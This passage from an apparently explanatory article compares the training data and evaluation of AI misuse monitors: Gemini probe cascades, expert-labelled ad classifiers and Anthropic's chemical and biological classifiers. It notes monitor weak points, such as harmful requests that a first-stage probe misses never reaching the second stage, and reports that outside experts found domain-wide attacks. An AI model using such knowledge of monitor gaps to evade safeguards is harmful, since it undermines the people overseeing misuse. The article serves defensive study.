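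The Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears low-scoring prompts and flags high-scoring ones, and a language model decides the cases in between. When the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimated error was lower than for the probe or the language model alone, although Kramár and colleagues warn that the uncertainty is large.

A cascade mostly helps by letting the first stage raise more false alarms. It does not help with harmful requests that the first stage scores as safe, because the second stage never receives them. If the first-stage probe forwards 98% of harmful requests and the second stage catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93%. The first stage may therefore need fewer kinds of harmless examples in its training data, but it still needs data that lets it recognize every kind of harm that matters.

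The second stage also helps less if it has learned the same shortcut as the first. Anthropic trains both stages on data from the same process, although Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a classifier agreed less than those of two classifiers. Gemini's second stage follows written instructions instead of learning from the probe's 3,175 examples, so it can't pick up a shortcut from them.

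### A few hundred expert labels

Google's advertising division reports the largest reduction in data. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how the division selects examples for models that detect prohibited ads, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large collection of ads. The developers then group similar ads and look for pairs that are close together but have different labels. Experts label these pairs, and the developers train the model on some of the expert labels and test it on the rest. They repeat the process until the model stops improving.

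They measured agreement between the model and the experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people each label 5% of ads as clickbait at random, they agree 90.5% of the time. Agreement of 95% would therefore give a kappa of only 0.47. The table compares models trained on about 100,000 crowdworker labels with models trained on 250 to 450 expert labels.

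| Model and task | Crowd labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved on both tasks with less than 1% of the data, and the smaller model did about equally well with either set. But the small set also had better labels. Agreement between crowdworkers and experts was 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, while agreement among experts was about 0.8. The two sets also contained different ads, and about 40% of those in the small set were prohibited, compared with about 5% in the large one.

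The test favored the expert-labeled set because its ads and the test ads were selected the same way. The results show that the larger model got better at difficult cases, not that it would do better on ordinary ads. To isolate the effect of selection, the developers could ask experts to label a few hundred randomly chosen ads with the same share of prohibited ones, then train a model on those.

Krause and Chang found that expert agreement had to exceed 0.8 for the small set to reliably outperform the crowd labels. Skywork-Reward, the curated set of comparisons for reward models, also lost its advantage when researchers reversed a fifth of its labels. Labeling mistakes are most likely on close pairs of ads with different labels, so selecting these pairs without labeling them carefully could make a model worse.

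### How the developers' choices compare

The developers narrowed different things:

| Monitor | Number of examples | Sources | Harmless examples close to the harmful ones | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical-weapons classifier, Sharma and colleagues | Large; more helped | One generation process, plus contractors' harmless texts | Permitted chemistry | Chemical weapons |
| Bioweapons monitors, Cunningham and colleagues | About 70,000 | An early version of the same process | From written rules on permitted content | Biological weapons |
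| Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues | 3,175 | User traffic, experts and synthetic conversations | Legitimate security questions | Cyber misuse |
| Ad classifiers, Krause and Chang | 250–450 | Ads selected from a large collection | Similar ads with different labels | One advertising policy at a time |

All four training sets have a narrow target and include harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. The largest has more than 100 times as many examples as the smallest, and none of the reports presents using fewer sources as an advantage. Only for the ad classifiers did a much smaller training set do better than a larger one, and the two sets also differed in their labels and share of prohibited ads.

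Most of the evidence, including the results for the Gemini probes and the ad classifiers, comes from the developers' own tests. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own test collection, within limits on false alarms, so their reported detection rate of over 95% may be somewhat optimistic. No attackers tried specifically to defeat the bioweapons monitors that use less compute.

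Anthropic's paid testers were more independent, but the company chose the questions and graded the answers. In the test of the small classifier followed by a larger one, no paid tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the paid program used automated tools and substantial effort to find attacks that worked across the whole domain.

False-alarm rates also depend on how cautious a company chooses to be. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, and it widened this safety margin for its model Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request, the system can switch to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that reduced these switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5.1 kept a wide margin for cybersecurity but produced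 fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. A lower false-alarm rate is evidence of better training data only if the classifier still catches the same share of harmful requests.
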